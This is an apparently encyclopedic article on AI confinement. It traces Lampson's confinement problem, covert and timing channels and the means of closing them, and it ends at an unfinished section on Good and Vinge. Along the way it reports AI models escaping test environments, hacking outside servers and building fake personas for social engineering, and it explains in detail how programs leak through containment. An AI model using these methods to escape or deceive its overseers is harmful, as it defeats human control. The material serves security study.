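# AI confinement as a computer-security problem, from Lampson's 1973 note to leakproofing proposals

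## What it means to seal off a program

AI confinement means running an artificial intelligence program under constraints that stop it from passing information to anyone except its authorised user. The idea comes from computer security, where Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) posed the problem for ordinary programs. Later writers applied it to machines more intelligent than people. They also use the terms AI boxing, AI containment and leakproofing, with little difference in meaning.

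Suppose a small firm pays to use another company's program to calculate its payroll taxes. The firm has no particular reason to trust the program and cannot read its code, which is a trade secret. But the program cannot compute the tax without the salaries, so the firm has to provide them. Lampson calls the firm the customer, the program the service, and the company that wrote it the owner. Access controls, the ordinary tools of computer security, let the customer block the service from everything on the machine except the salary file, but they do not protect the salaries themselves, because the service has permission to read them.

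Lampson saw two ways a service could still harm its customer, by doing its job badly or by leaking the customer's data to the service's owner. A customer who receives a wrong tax figure can use it as evidence to claim compensation, but a leak generally leaves no trace. Lampson thought technical safeguards had some hope of preventing leaks, and he called constraining a service so that it cannot leak data the confinement problem.

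Lampson's definition treats confinement as a constraint on a program while it runs rather than a property of the program, so the same code can run confined on one machine and unconfined on another. A confinement scheme must guarantee that a confined program cannot leak, even if some programs that work outside confinement fail inside it. This is difficult because the customer needs the service's output and so cannot protect secrets by declining to run it.

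### Secrecy, action and influence

People seal off programs for at least three reasons, and a barrier that serves one of them may be no help with the others.

Lampson's concern was secrecy. He did not mind what else a service did, as long as it kept the customer's data, such as salaries, from outsiders.

Preventing a program from acting is different from preventing it from leaking secrets. A program with no secrets to leak can still delete files, break into other computers or install copies of itself elsewhere. In this case, the people running the program are protecting the outside world, and they may not care what the program knows. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that versions of their models had broken out of restricted test environments, reached the internet and hacked the servers of outside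 companies. The developers were testing the models' hacking ability at the time, so the tests called for some kind of attack, but not on real companies.

A program that can only display text can still affect the world by influencing people who read the text and act on it. The tax program does this innocently, since the firm pays whatever figure appears. Another program might display false or manipulative text. Security specialists use the term "social engineering" for attacks that deceive or persuade people instead of breaking software. The Harvard Gazette also reported that the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, had found AI agents doing this in its own security tests on the two companies. The agents had created fake online personas to gain improper access to real people and firms.

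Research on containers for AI covers all three aims. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) wanted containers that would let researchers study an intelligent program while guarding against information leakage, cyberattacks and social engineering from inside. An earlier paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), describes more specific dangers from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Such a system might tamper with its test environment, copy itself onto the internet, or persuade its developers and operators to do something dangerous. The first two are actions, but the third is a form of influence that a barrier built only to stop network traffic would not block.

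One definition can still cover most of this ground, because a program affects anything outside its computer by sending signals. A command to a motor, a request to a web server and a sentence on a screen are all information. If nothing unauthorised gets out, neither the salaries nor an attack on a server gets out. "Escape" here therefore means any exchange of information with the outside that the people in charge of the confinement did not authorise, even if the program's code stays where it is.

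Influence fits this definition badly, because a persuasive sentence travels along a channel that the operators deliberately opened and authorised. Closing that channel would defeat the purpose of running the program, since a customer who asks for an answer is asking to be influenced by it. The operators can only restrict what kind of answer comes through, or how much of it.

### Barriers and bits

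An operating system, such as Windows, Linux or Android, starts a computer's other programs, divides the processor's time among them, and controls the memory, disks and network connection. A running program is called a process. Each process has its own region of memory, which the operating system stops other processes from reading or altering. To do anything beyond calculating in its own memory, such as opening a file or sending a message, a process has to make a request to the operating system, which can refuse. Most ways of sealing off a program work by refusing such requests.

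A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system, or additional software, refuses nearly all of a program's requests. The tax program might be allowed to read one file and write another, but not to access the network. Web browsers run the code of web pages in sandboxes for much the same reason as the firm would, because the code comes from strangers.

A virtual machine goes further and imitates a whole computer in software. The program inside runs under its own operating system and has what looks like its own disk and network card. The disk is a file on the host computer, and the network card is software that the host's owner can disconnect. Writers on AI often use "container" loosely for any restricted environment of this sort.

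An air-gapped computer has no network connection, wired or wireless, to any other computer. Data cross the gap only when someone carries over a storage device or reads the screen. A cautious operator can combine all of these barriers by running the program in a sandbox inside a virtual machine on an air-gapped computer.

A sandbox or virtual machine holds only as long as the software enforcing it has no error that the program inside can exploit, and an air gap depends on the habits of the people who carry data or devices across it. Isolation also leaves some leaks open even when it works as designed. *Confinement* (Hook, 2007), a set of lecture slides for a university course on computer security, places virtual machines and sandboxes under isolation and covert channels under a separate heading. A covert channel is a leak through something that nobody meant to carry information. For example,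 two programs in separate virtual machines on one computer may still share its processor, so that one runs more slowly when the other is busy. One program can then send the other a message by alternating between busy and idle periods.

How much a program leaks matters as well as whether it leaks, and leakage is measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely alternatives, such as the outcomes of a fair coin toss. A yes-or-no answer therefore carries at most one bit. Each further bit doubles the number of alternatives, so 2 bits settle a choice among four and 10 bits a choice among 1,024. In general, identifying one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits.

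Even a small number of bits can be worth stealing. Lampson noted that a service can encode its customer's data in the bill, since the service's owner receives a copy, and that suitably restricting the form of bills would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. A person's birthday, without the year, fits in nine bits, and a nine-digit identity number fits in thirty.

Bits measure only the quantity of information. An engineer who asks whether a dam will hold and is told "yes" receives at most one bit, but many lives may depend on that answer. Limiting the bits a program can output is therefore a more natural way to protect secrets than to control the program's influence, because a short answer to the wrong question can do as much damage as a long one.

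### Superintelligence, operators and oracles

Most of the argument about AI confinement concerns programs far more capable than a tax calculator. David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), a philosopher's analysis of what might follow once machines outdo people, sets out a scale that later writers have found convenient. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which Chalmers also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A superintelligence is therefore far more capable than any person in nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

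The scale depends on the assumptions that intelligence exists and that it can be compared between systems. Chalmers acknowledged that someone might deny either assumption, and adopted both for simplicity. He also assumed that speed and intelligence are separate, so a machine does not become more intelligent just by running faster. This distinction matters for confinement because a fast system and an intelligent one may require different precautions.

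Chalmers set aside disputes about machine consciousness by stipulating that only behaviour counts, meaning the physical outputs a system produces or is disposed to produce. This suits confinement well, because a leaked password or a misleading message has the same consequences whether or not the system is conscious.

An operator is anyone who questions, observes or guards a confined system. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, challenged an arrangement in which an AI is kept in sealed hardware and can affect the world only through a single communications channel to its original programmers, who keep it there until they are convinced that it is safe. In his role-played version, one person, the gatekeeper, converses with the AI by text and has sole power to release it. This power makes the operator part of the barrier, much as the operating system is part of a sandbox.

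An oracle is an AI whose only permitted action is to answer questions. Confinement concerns the conditions under which a program runs, so an oracle can be unconfined and answer anyone's questions over the open internet. A confined AI might also answer no questions and instead live in a simulated world while researchers watch. The confined oracle is still the central case in the literature because it keeps the output as narrow as possible without cutting it off.

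### The question

The dispute over confining a superintelligence is about whether any arrangement can confine it enough and still leave it useful enough. Meeting only one of these requirements is easy, since an unpowered computer in a locked vault is thoroughly confined and an AI with free use of the internet may be very useful.

"Useful" here can refer to the system's work, such as a proof, a design or a medical treatment, or to knowledge about the system itself. *The AGI Containment Problem* starts from the second kind of usefulness. It says that careful developers will want to test an AGI thoroughly before they use it, but that testing a system of human intelligence or above may itself be unsafe. A container that let out only the results of such tests would be very useful to a developer deciding whether to go further, though useless to a customer.

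Sceptics have made three distinct claims about confinement. The first is that it is impossible, because a sufficiently intelligent system will get out of any container. Proving this would require ruling out every arrangement, including those nobody has thought of yet. The second is that confinement is useless, because a container tight enough to hold the system would let out nothing worth having. Anyone who argues this concedes that some container would hold, and objects only to what is lost by using it. The third is that confinement works only for a while, in which case its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do with it. Supporters can also aim for delay. In *Leakproofing the Singularity*, Roman Yampolskiy (2012) offered his own protocol as a way to make confinement more secure, which might delay harm while people benefited from the superintelligence.

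The main contributions, in order of date, are these:

- I. J. Good (1965), a statistician, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any human.
- Lampson (1973) stated the confinement problem for ordinary programs.
- Eric Drexler (1986), an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine and use their results safely.
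- Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay by a mathematician and science-fiction writer, rejected Drexler's proposal as impractical.
- Yudkowsky (2002) published the rules for a role-played test of whether an AI could talk its way past a human gatekeeper.
- Chalmers (2010) discussed a "leakproof" simulated world, from which nothing, including information, gets out.
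- Yampolskiy (2012) put Chalmers's problem into Lampson's terms and named it the AI confinement problem.

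## Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson wrote his three-page note at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center and published it in the October 1973 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal. In *Oral history interview with Butler Lampson* (2014), he discussed his earlier work on time-sharing systems, in which many people use one computer at once.

Time-sharing created the confinement problem. Lampson (2015) recalled in *Perspectives on Security* that security was easy in the 1950s because users brought their data to the machine, controlled it while they worked and took everything away afterwards. On a time-sharing system, each user still wants a private machine, but users also want to share data and programs such as the payroll-tax service.

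By 1973 designers already knew how one program could run another that it did not trust without exposing all its own files. Lampson's *Dynamic protection structures* had described a method in 1969. Under this method, a program can use a file only if it holds a capability for that file, a name that programs can pass around but cannot alter or forge. Each program runs in a domain, a collection of capabilities. The customer can therefore start the tax service in a domain that includes the salary file but none of the customer's other files, and can stop the service if it runs out of control.

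### What access control leaves open

Access control prevents neither faulty performance nor leaks. Lampson saw no general technical solution to faulty performance short of program certification. Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined certifying as checking that a mechanism is accurate, correct and complete. A customer who cannot read the tax program's code cannot do this. Lampson therefore set faulty performance aside, and none of his rules would stop a confined service from returning the wrong tax figure.

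Lampson concentrated on leaks, which are hard to notice. Jonathan Millen, a researcher on covert channels, explained in an interview with Muehlhauser that data stolen through a covert channel are still in their original place.

A customer could avoid the danger by using only programs written in-house, or by auditing every line of the others. Saltzer and Schroeder thought that most organisations could not afford this. They offered confinement as an alternative and credited Lampson with the term.

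### Seven ways to leak

Lampson wanted to confine an arbitrary program, so he could not assume anything about what the service would try. He began with a list of possible leaks, numbered from 0:

0. A service that has memory can collect the customer's data, wait for its owner to call it, and then return the data to the owner.
1. The service can write the data into a permanent file in its owner's directory, for the owner to read later.
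2. The service can create a temporary file and give its owner access to it. Lampson thought it unreasonable to forbid temporary files, because programs need them for ordinary work. The owner only has to check often enough to catch the file before the service finishes and the file disappears.
3. The service can send a message to a program that its owner controls, using the operating system's own facility for communication between programs.
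4. The service can encode data in its bill. If the owner also pays for the computing that the service uses, the service can encode data in the amount of processor time it consumes, although this route closes if the customer pays for the computing instead.
5. If the operating system prevents programs from reading and writing a file at the same time, the service can signal to its owner by opening and closing files.
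6. The service can vary the load it puts on the computer, and another program can detect the changes in performance.

If the firm expects a bill of about $80 and cannot check the exact amount, the service can set the cents to any of 100 values, which conveys about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100).

Lampson credited the examples of file locks and system load to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. These examples need more explanation than the others because the service never sends data directly to anyone.

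### Passing a bit with three files

Operating systems often have interlocks that stop one program from writing a file while another is reading it, so that the reader does not get a mixture of old and new data. Suppose the tax service can read, but not write, some files that its owner can write, such as tables of tax rates that the owner updates every year. Whenever the service has one of these files open for reading, a program belonging to the owner will get an error if it tries to open the same file for writing. The owner's program can therefore find out whether the file is open, which is one bit of information, whatever the file contains.

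Lampson treated each file as a variable that is true when a program has the file open and false when the file is closed. He gave three short procedures for using it:

- To set the variable to true, a program tries to open the file and keeps trying until it succeeds.
- To set it to false, the program closes the file.
- To find out the value, the other program tries to open the file. If it gets an error, the value is true. If it succeeds, the file must have been closed, so the value is false, and the program closes the file again to leave things as they were.

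Sending a message takes more than one file, because the two programs take turns on the processor at times they do not control. If the file stays open for a while, the receiver cannot tell whether the sender means 1 or 111. Lampson's solution uses three files. The sender keeps the first, data, open for a 1 and closed for a 0. The sender opens the second, sendclock, when a bit is ready, and the receiver opens the third, receiveclock, after reading the bit.

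This is how the service sends a 1, starting with all three files closed:

| Step | data | sendclock | receiveclock |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service opens data | open | closed | closed |
| The service opens sendclock | open | open | closed |
| The owner's program finds sendclock open, tries data, gets an error and records a 1 | open | open | closed |
| The owner's program opens receiveclock | open | open | open |
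| The service finds receiveclock open and closes sendclock | open | closed | open |
| The owner's program finds sendclock closed and closes receiveclock | open | closed | closed |
| The service finds receiveclock closed and prepares the next bit | open | closed | closed |

To send a 0, the service makes sure the data file is closed and otherwise follows the same steps. Both programs must close their clock files at the end of each round so that reopening them sends a new signal.

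Because each program waits for the other, the method works no matter how the operating system divides the processor's time. A salary in whole dollars below $131,072 fits in 17 bits, so the service can send it in 17 rounds. Later systems have the same weakness. For example, *MES-Attacks* (2022) describes a channel that uses Linux file locks.

### Signalling through system load

A service can signal through its use of memory as well as the processor. When main memory is too small for all the running programs, the operating system moves blocks of data, called pages, between memory and disk. The service can send a 1 by causing a lot of this paging and a 0 by causing very little, while its owner's program measures how quickly the computer responds.

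This channel is noisy because other people's programs also slow the computer down. Lampson pointed out that information theory provides encodings that get a message through reliably despite the noise, however small the service's effect on performance, as long as that effect is not zero.

The simplest such encoding is repetition. Suppose the receiver reads each signal correctly only 60% of the time and its errors are independent. If the service sends every bit 101 times and the receiver takes the majority, the receiver will get about 2% of the bits wrong. With 501 repetitions, the error rate falls to about three in a million. Repetition slows transmission, and Lampson acknowledged that the data rate might be very low.

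### From isolation to a trusted supervisor

Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning it cannot keep information from one call to the next. Otherwise a service could leak nothing while working for a customer, then give away the customer's data when the service's owner called it later. Lampson thought most existing systems made this rule easy to enforce. In ALGOL, for example, a procedure is memoryless if it uses no variables that persist between calls or are shared with the rest of the program.

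A memoryless program is guaranteed to be confined if it also follows a rule Lampson called total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He defined a call as any transfer of control that the confined program causes.

Total isolation is impractical because it rules out calls to the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages the machine for all its users. A service must call the supervisor even to open the salary file. Forbidding only suspicious requests would not help, because the interlock leak uses only requests to open and close files. Some calls are also implicit. The supervisor takes over without any request when a program needs a page that is on disk or when its turn on the processor ends, and these events make it possible to signal through system load.

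Lampson therefore allowed a confined program to call other programs as long as they were confined too. If the tax service uses someone else's program to sort the employees, that program will see their salaries, so it has to run under the same constraints to keep them from leaking.

Under Lampson's transitivity rule, any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless it is trusted. The customer has to trust the supervisor, which cannot be confined because its job includes writing files and carrying messages for everyone on the machine. For Lampson, trusting it meant believing that it would neither leak the data itself nor help a confined program do so.

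The second half of that definition of trust is harder to meet. A supervisor with ordinary file interlocks may leak nothing itself, but it still helps the service to leak. Its designers have to find and block every channel of this sort.

### Finding every channel

Lampson thought the number of channels through a supervisor was surprisingly large but certainly not infinite. He conceded that there was unlikely to be any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. His examples covered every kind of channel he could think of, and he treated them as a complete list for what he called a plausibility argument. The note therefore shows how a confined system might work if its designers had found all the channels, but gives them no way to know that they had.

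Lampson divided the channels into three classes. Storage channels use anything the supervisor maintains that the service can write and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later. Examples are permanent files, temporary files, messages and interlocks. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels are all the others, such as the service's effect on system load.

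Interlocks are among the storage channels because the service, though it writes nothing in the files, changes the supervisor's record of which files are open, and the owner's program can test that record. Later writers have classified them differently. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, a set of university lecture slides, lists locks together with system load as covert channels.

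Lampson considered storage channels fairly straightforward to block. For the interlock leak, he suggested that the supervisor copy a file if someone tries to write to it while a confined program is reading it. The confined program continues reading the copy, and the write proceeds without an error. The owner's program then gets the same result whether or not the service has the file open, so the result carries no information. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar precaution, which is to give a borrowed program no authority to decide who else may read the files it creates.

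The difficulty is knowing what counts as storage. A designer who thinks only of the contents of files, for example, will miss the record of which files are open. Lampson then turned from storage channels to the other two classes.

### Masking and enforcement

The customer cannot close a legitimate channel, because the owner needs a bill to get paid. Lampson's solution, which he called masking, is to have the customer determine everything the confined program puts into legitimate and covert channels.

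Letting customers write their own bills is much like how companies already buy goods, though Lampson admitted that it sounds absurd. A buyer sends a purchase order that states the price, and the seller can accept or reject it. The buyer works out the price from terms the seller has published. If the tax service costs $2 per employee, a firm with 40 employees writes an order for $80. The service's owner learns that the firm has 40 employees, which the firm chose to disclose, but the service cannot hide a salary in the amount. Lampson added that a trusted intermediary could calculate the bill automatically from a precise statement of the terms.

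This works only if the customer or the intermediary can calculate the price without relying on the service. The service must also accept or reject the order before it sees the salaries, since otherwise its decision could leak up to one bit of information about them.

To mask covert channels, the customer specifies, for example, how much processor time the service will appear to use and how often it will appear to use the disk. The customer cannot make the service comply, so Lampson added a rule of enforcement, which requires the supervisor to ensure that the confined program's effect on covert channels matches the customer's specification.

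Suppose the customer specifies one minute of running time and 500 disk requests at regular intervals. If the service would finish in 40 seconds, the supervisor slows it down. If the service makes only 450 requests, the supervisor adds 50 dummy requests. An observer sees the same activity whatever the salaries are. If the service needs more than a minute, the supervisor has to cut it off without an answer, which Lampson's definition of confinement allows.

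A program that stops can still leak information. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that its user may ask the original author for help and so reveal that it stopped. A dishonest tax service could be written to fail whenever anyone in the firm using it earns more than $200,000, and the service's owner would learn this from the firm's complaint. None of Lampson's seven examples covers this leak, which passes through the customer instead of the supervisor. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that complete confinement on a shared system was very difficult and perhaps impossible.

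Lampson called enforcement conceptually straightforward but warned that it might take a lot of computing resources. In the example, the supervisor wastes a third of the running time and a tenth of the disk requests to hide the variation. For customers willing to accept some leakage, Lampson offered the less wasteful alternative of limiting the capacity of the covert channels (the highest rate at which they can carry information reliably). With a limit of one bit per minute, a ten-minute run leaks at most ten bits, too few for an arbitrary 17-bit salary but enough to answer ten yes-or-no questions. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that a limit on leakage therefore need not limit harm, because a service that can reason can use its few bits to send the most damaging fact.

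## Finding, measuring and closing covert channels

In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), Steven Lipner looked for a way to prove that an operating system confines the programs it runs. He worked at the MITRE Corporation, which did research for the US government. Military computers had a problem similar to the one Lampson described, because they held secret files and ran programs that nobody had fully checked.

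### Labels and virtual time

The Bell-LaPadula model, a set of rules for such computers, gives every file and every running program a security level. A program may read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it. *The Confinement Problem* (Crowell, Ng and colleagues, 2013), a review of forty years of work on Lampson's question, gives the usual short form, "no read up" and "no write down".

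In the payroll example, the firm's salary file would be labeled private and the tax tables public. The tax service runs at the private level, so it can read both, but everything it writes is also private. The service owner's program runs at the public level and cannot read anything the service writes. Ordinary file permissions do not provide this protection because a borrowed program acts with its user's authority and can give the user's files away, as *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) explains. The labels work because neither the service nor its user can change them.

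The designers have to label everything that can hold information. Lipner thought this difficult but possible, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*. He concluded that such rules could close Lampson's storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency.

System load is harder, because a delay is not an object that anyone can label. Lipner suggested giving each program a virtual time that depends only on its own activity. If the owner's program times a million additions, its clock should advance by the same amount however busy the tax service keeps the processor. But someone at a terminal can still use a watch to time when the results appear.

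Hiding the delays from everyone wastes processor time. Multicians, a website about the Multics time-sharing system, explains that closing one such channel would require the scheduler to reserve processor time in advance for the more secret programs and leave the processor idle whenever they did not need it. If the scheduler gave the spare time to less secret programs, those programs could detect the difference. Lipner, quoted by Hook, wrote that closing these channels seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". He thought closing them might be impossible wherever programs share physical resources.

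### Storage and timing

Later writers broadened Lampson's term "covert channel" to include storage channels, and they call the other covert channels timing channels. In a timing channel, one program varies its use of the system so that another detects a change in response time.

Some channels belong to both classes. Shmatikov gives the example of two virtual machines that share a disk. The disk's arm sweeps across the tracks and serves requests in the order it reaches them. The sender leaves the arm on one side or the other of an agreed position by reading data from that side. The receiver then requests data from both sides and checks which arrives first. The arm's position is a stored value, but the receiver infers it from the order in which the data arrive, without a clock. Taking every clock away from confined programs would therefore leave this channel open.

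Gligor saw no fundamental difference between storage and timing channels, and kept the distinction only to match the US government's evaluation standard. A storage channel becomes a timing channel if the sender and receiver use a clock instead of a shared variable to stay in step, and the reverse change turns it back.

### Searching for channels

A system proven to obey the Bell-LaPadula rules can still have storage channels. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalled finishing such a proof for an experimental operating-system kernel. The kernel's designer then explained that a secret program could signal to a less secret one by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct but covered only labelled objects, which did not include the remaining disk space.

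Kemmerer (1983), in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, proposed a systematic way to look for such omissions. The analyst lists every attribute of the system that programs share and every operation that they can request. In a table of attributes against operations, the analyst marks R where an operation reads an attribute and M where it modifies one. A small part of the matrix for a file system might look like this:

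| Shared attribute | Read a file | Write to a file | Open a file | Close a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of a file | R | M | | |
| Whether a file is open | | | R, M | M |
| Free disk space | | R, M | | |

Writing to a file reads the free disk space, because the attempt fails when the disk is full.

The analyst next adds indirect readings. If the system records its free space in a log, for example, any operation that reads the log also reads the free space. Every attribute with both an R and an M is a candidate. The analyst rules out a candidate if the access rules already permit the communication, if the information is useless, or if the sender and receiver are the same program. Whatever remains is a potential channel, and the analyst tries to construct a realistic way of using it.

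The method finds the file interlock and the disk quota without anyone having to think of them first, if the list of attributes is complete. Gligor compared a matrix built from the reference manuals of Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, with an automated analysis of the system's source code. For one of the three variables examined, the manuals omitted about half the relevant operations.

Automated tools can raise false alarms. Some traced how values pass from one variable to another and reported every flow that might break the rules. On SCOMP, a secure system built by Honeywell, such a tool left 68 suspect flows, of which 14 caused covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line test program, and all but one were false. Someone has to examine each report by hand. One method that avoided most false alarms took two programmer-years to apply to Secure Xenix.

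### Noninterference

No search, however long, can establish that no covert channel remains. Proving that requires an exact definition, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave in 1982 and called noninterference. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second sees afterwards.

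Treat the computer as a machine that takes inputs from several users and returns outputs to them. Let X be the tax service and Y its owner's program. Take any sequence of inputs w that ends with an input from Y, and let Y(w) be the output that Y then receives. Deleting all of X's inputs from w gives a shorter sequence, w/X. X is noninterfering with Y if, for every such w,

Y(w) = Y(w/X).

The owner's program must therefore see exactly what it would have seen if the service had done nothing since the machine started. Ordinary file interlocks fail this test because whether the owner's program gets an error depends on whether the service has asked to open a tax table. Copying the file, as Lampson proposed, removes that dependence.

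The definition covers the whole history because a machine could store a signal and release it much later. Nobody can check every possible history, but Goguen and Meseguer proved in 1984 that checking single steps is enough. Two states are equivalent for Y if no present or future output could show Y which one the machine is in. X is noninterfering with Y if and only if every input from X leaves the machine in a state equivalent, for Y, to the one before it.

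A noninterference proof applies only to the outputs included in the model. If the model includes error messages but not how long they take to arrive, a system can satisfy noninterference and still have timing channels.

### How much a noisy channel carries

Noninterference also doesn't distinguish a large leak from a tiny one. Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, connected it to information theory, which can measure the size of a leak. He proved that noninterference implies zero information flow if X's inputs are independent of everyone else's, but found that information flow can also be zero without noninterference.

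His example is a machine that stores a single bit, which three users can see and flip. Two of the users are the service and its owner's program. The service interferes with the owner's program, since each flip changes what the owner sees. But if the third user flips the bit unpredictably, so that odd and even numbers of flips are equally likely, the owner's program gets no information about what the service did.

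If the third user is slightly predictable, some information gets through. Let p be the probability that the other flips reverse the service's signal. The channel's capacity in bits per use is

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) measures the receiver's uncertainty about whether noise has reversed a signal. Each use of the channel carries a full bit when p is 0, because H(p) is then 0, and nothing when p is 0.5, because H(p) is then 1. The formula applies to any channel that sends one of two signals at a time and reverses each one independently with probability p.

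Suppose the service can signal ten times a second with an error rate of 0.49, so the receiver reads each signal correctly only 51% of the time. The capacity is about 0.000289 bits per signal, which gives 0.0029 bits a second, or about 249 bits a day. A nine-digit identity number takes 30 bits, so the service could leak eight of them a day.

More noise would greatly reduce the leak, but only an error rate of exactly 0.5 would stop it. Near p = 0.5, capacity falls with the square of the receiver's advantage over guessing. An error rate of 0.499 would cut the leak a hundredfold, to about 2.5 bits a day.

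Simple encodings fall far short of a channel's capacity. The sender in the earlier system-load example repeats each bit 501 times over a channel with a 40% error rate. The capacity of that channel is about 0.029 bits per use, so a good code needs only about 35 signals per bit.

A covert channel's actual capacity depends heavily on what other users are doing, as Millen warned. Gligor therefore told evaluators to assume the worst case, in which only the sender and receiver are running. On an IBM personal computer of the time, a Secure Xenix channel that worked by filling up a table of files had a capacity of 47.63 bits a second, and one that worked by testing whether a directory was empty had a capacity of 0.512 bits a second.

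### The Orange Book's limits

The US Department of Defense gave guidance on judging covert channel bandwidths in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, first published in 1983 and known as the Orange Book. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* treats a maximum bandwidth below 1 bit a second as acceptable in most settings and anything above 100 bits a second as high. It also recommends that, wherever possible, systems be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

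The upper figure came from the speed of computer terminals at the time, on the reasoning that nobody should call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device could print them. The lower figure was a compromise, since many slow channels were built deep into existing designs and removing them would hurt performance.

Neither limit considers what the data are worth. Gligor illustrated this with two cases:

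- A system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about two million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits a second would leak only 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the total, and auditors would probably notice it. That rate might be tolerable, though it is a hundred times the Orange Book's "high".
- Another system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits a second would leak a key in less than 11 minutes. Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits a second instead.

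The very noisy channel in the calculation above would fail that stricter limit. At 0.0029 bits a second, it could leak a 64-bit key in just over six hours, although its rate is more than 300 times lower than the rate considered acceptable in the Orange Book. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, argued that many applications should tolerate no such leakage, even at low rates. They had an idea for sharing data from a disk server without covert channels, but Millen reported that nobody ever built it, and suspected that sponsors had grown comfortable believing it was impossible.

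### Closing channels or slowing them down

The surest way to close a covert channel is to stop sharing the resource that carries it. If each security level has its own fixed portion of memory, programs can't signal to another level by using memory up, but some portions will sit idle while others run short.

Where sharing has to continue, designers can add noise or delay. Many systems number running programs consecutively, so a receiver can start two programs and see from their numbers whether the sender started one in between. Assigning the numbers at random reduces this leak to almost nothing, with almost no overhead. Similarly, "fuzzy time" randomly varies the relation between real time and the time that programs see. Gligor reported that it slowed a VAX computer by only 5–6%.

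Delays work best on events that are rare in legitimate use. For example, a system can wait before reporting that a table is full. This slows a sender that signals by repeatedly filling the table but hardly affects anyone else.

Auditing is a weaker defence. A sender can encrypt the data it leaks, so an auditor cannot tell from the log what was lost, and legitimate programs routinely use many of the same operations. Auditing is impractical for some timing channels in shared hardware.

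### Shared processors since 2018

Gligor called the channels in shared processors and memory connections fundamental because they appear in any system that shares hardware, whatever its operating system does. In his guide, he suggested running programs at the same time only when they had the same security level, and conceded that this could leave all but one processor idle.

Hardware also leaks information even when no program is trying to send it. In a side channel, an honest program reveals information through its normal operation. Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that the running time of some encryption software could reveal its secret key. The software did an extra multiplication for each key bit that was 1, and the multiplications took measurable time.

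In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that extended this problem to most modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions are coming next and carries them out early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work may already have changed which data are in the cache, a small, fast memory. A program can detect the change by measuring how quickly it can read various addresses. If the discarded work involved a secret, the timing can reveal the secret, even though the program has no permission to read it.

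Manufacturers and software developers have issued many fixes, but new variants keep appearing. In September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed VMScape, which affected several generations of AMD processors and some older Intel ones. It let a program inside a virtual machine read the memory of the host software running that machine. On one AMD processor it read about 32 bytes (256 bits) a second, more than twice the Orange Book's "high" rate. Because the leak ran into the virtual machine, a confined program could obtain the keys or passwords of the system confining it. Linux developers responded by making the system clear the processor's record of past branches, which the processor uses to make its guesses, before the host software resumes.

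### What a verified kernel guarantees

Software has improved more than hardware in this respect. When Gligor wrote in 1993, no formal method could show that the information flows in a system's code matched those in its specification. In 2009 the developers of seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, completed a computer-checked proof that the code does what its specification requires. By 2013 they had also proved a form of noninterference for suitably configured systems, which means that a program in one partition cannot signal to another through the kernel's stored data without permission.

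The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware behaves as described, and it doesn't cover timing channels. According to Crowell and colleagues, HiStar, a research operating system that tracks the flow of information, deals well with storage channels, but its model doesn't cover timing channels either. In 2019 researchers working on seL4 proposed adding "time protection", in which the kernel would divide the caches between programs, clear other traces of one program before running the next, and make every switch take a fixed time. This is close to Lampson's enforcement rule, and it depends on processors that let the kernel clear everything that could carry a signal.

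When a system is specified in detail, engineers can prove that modelled storage channels are absent and limit the rate of known timing channels, but they have no general method for showing that a real, shared machine leaks nothing. The covert-channel entry in the US federal catalogue of security controls, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, calls for developers to identify potential channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth, not to prove that there are none. The entry is not in any of the catalogue's standard sets of controls, even the one for high-impact systems.

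## Docility and thinking speed, from Good to Vinge

Engineers who searched operating systems for covert channels dealt with programs that did what their authors had written. Over the same decades, a few writers working largely apart from computer security asked how people could control a machine that came up with ideas its programmers hadn't thought of. Vinge, for example, cited Good and Drexler in 1993 but not Lampson, whose note had appeared in 1973.

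### Good's docile machine

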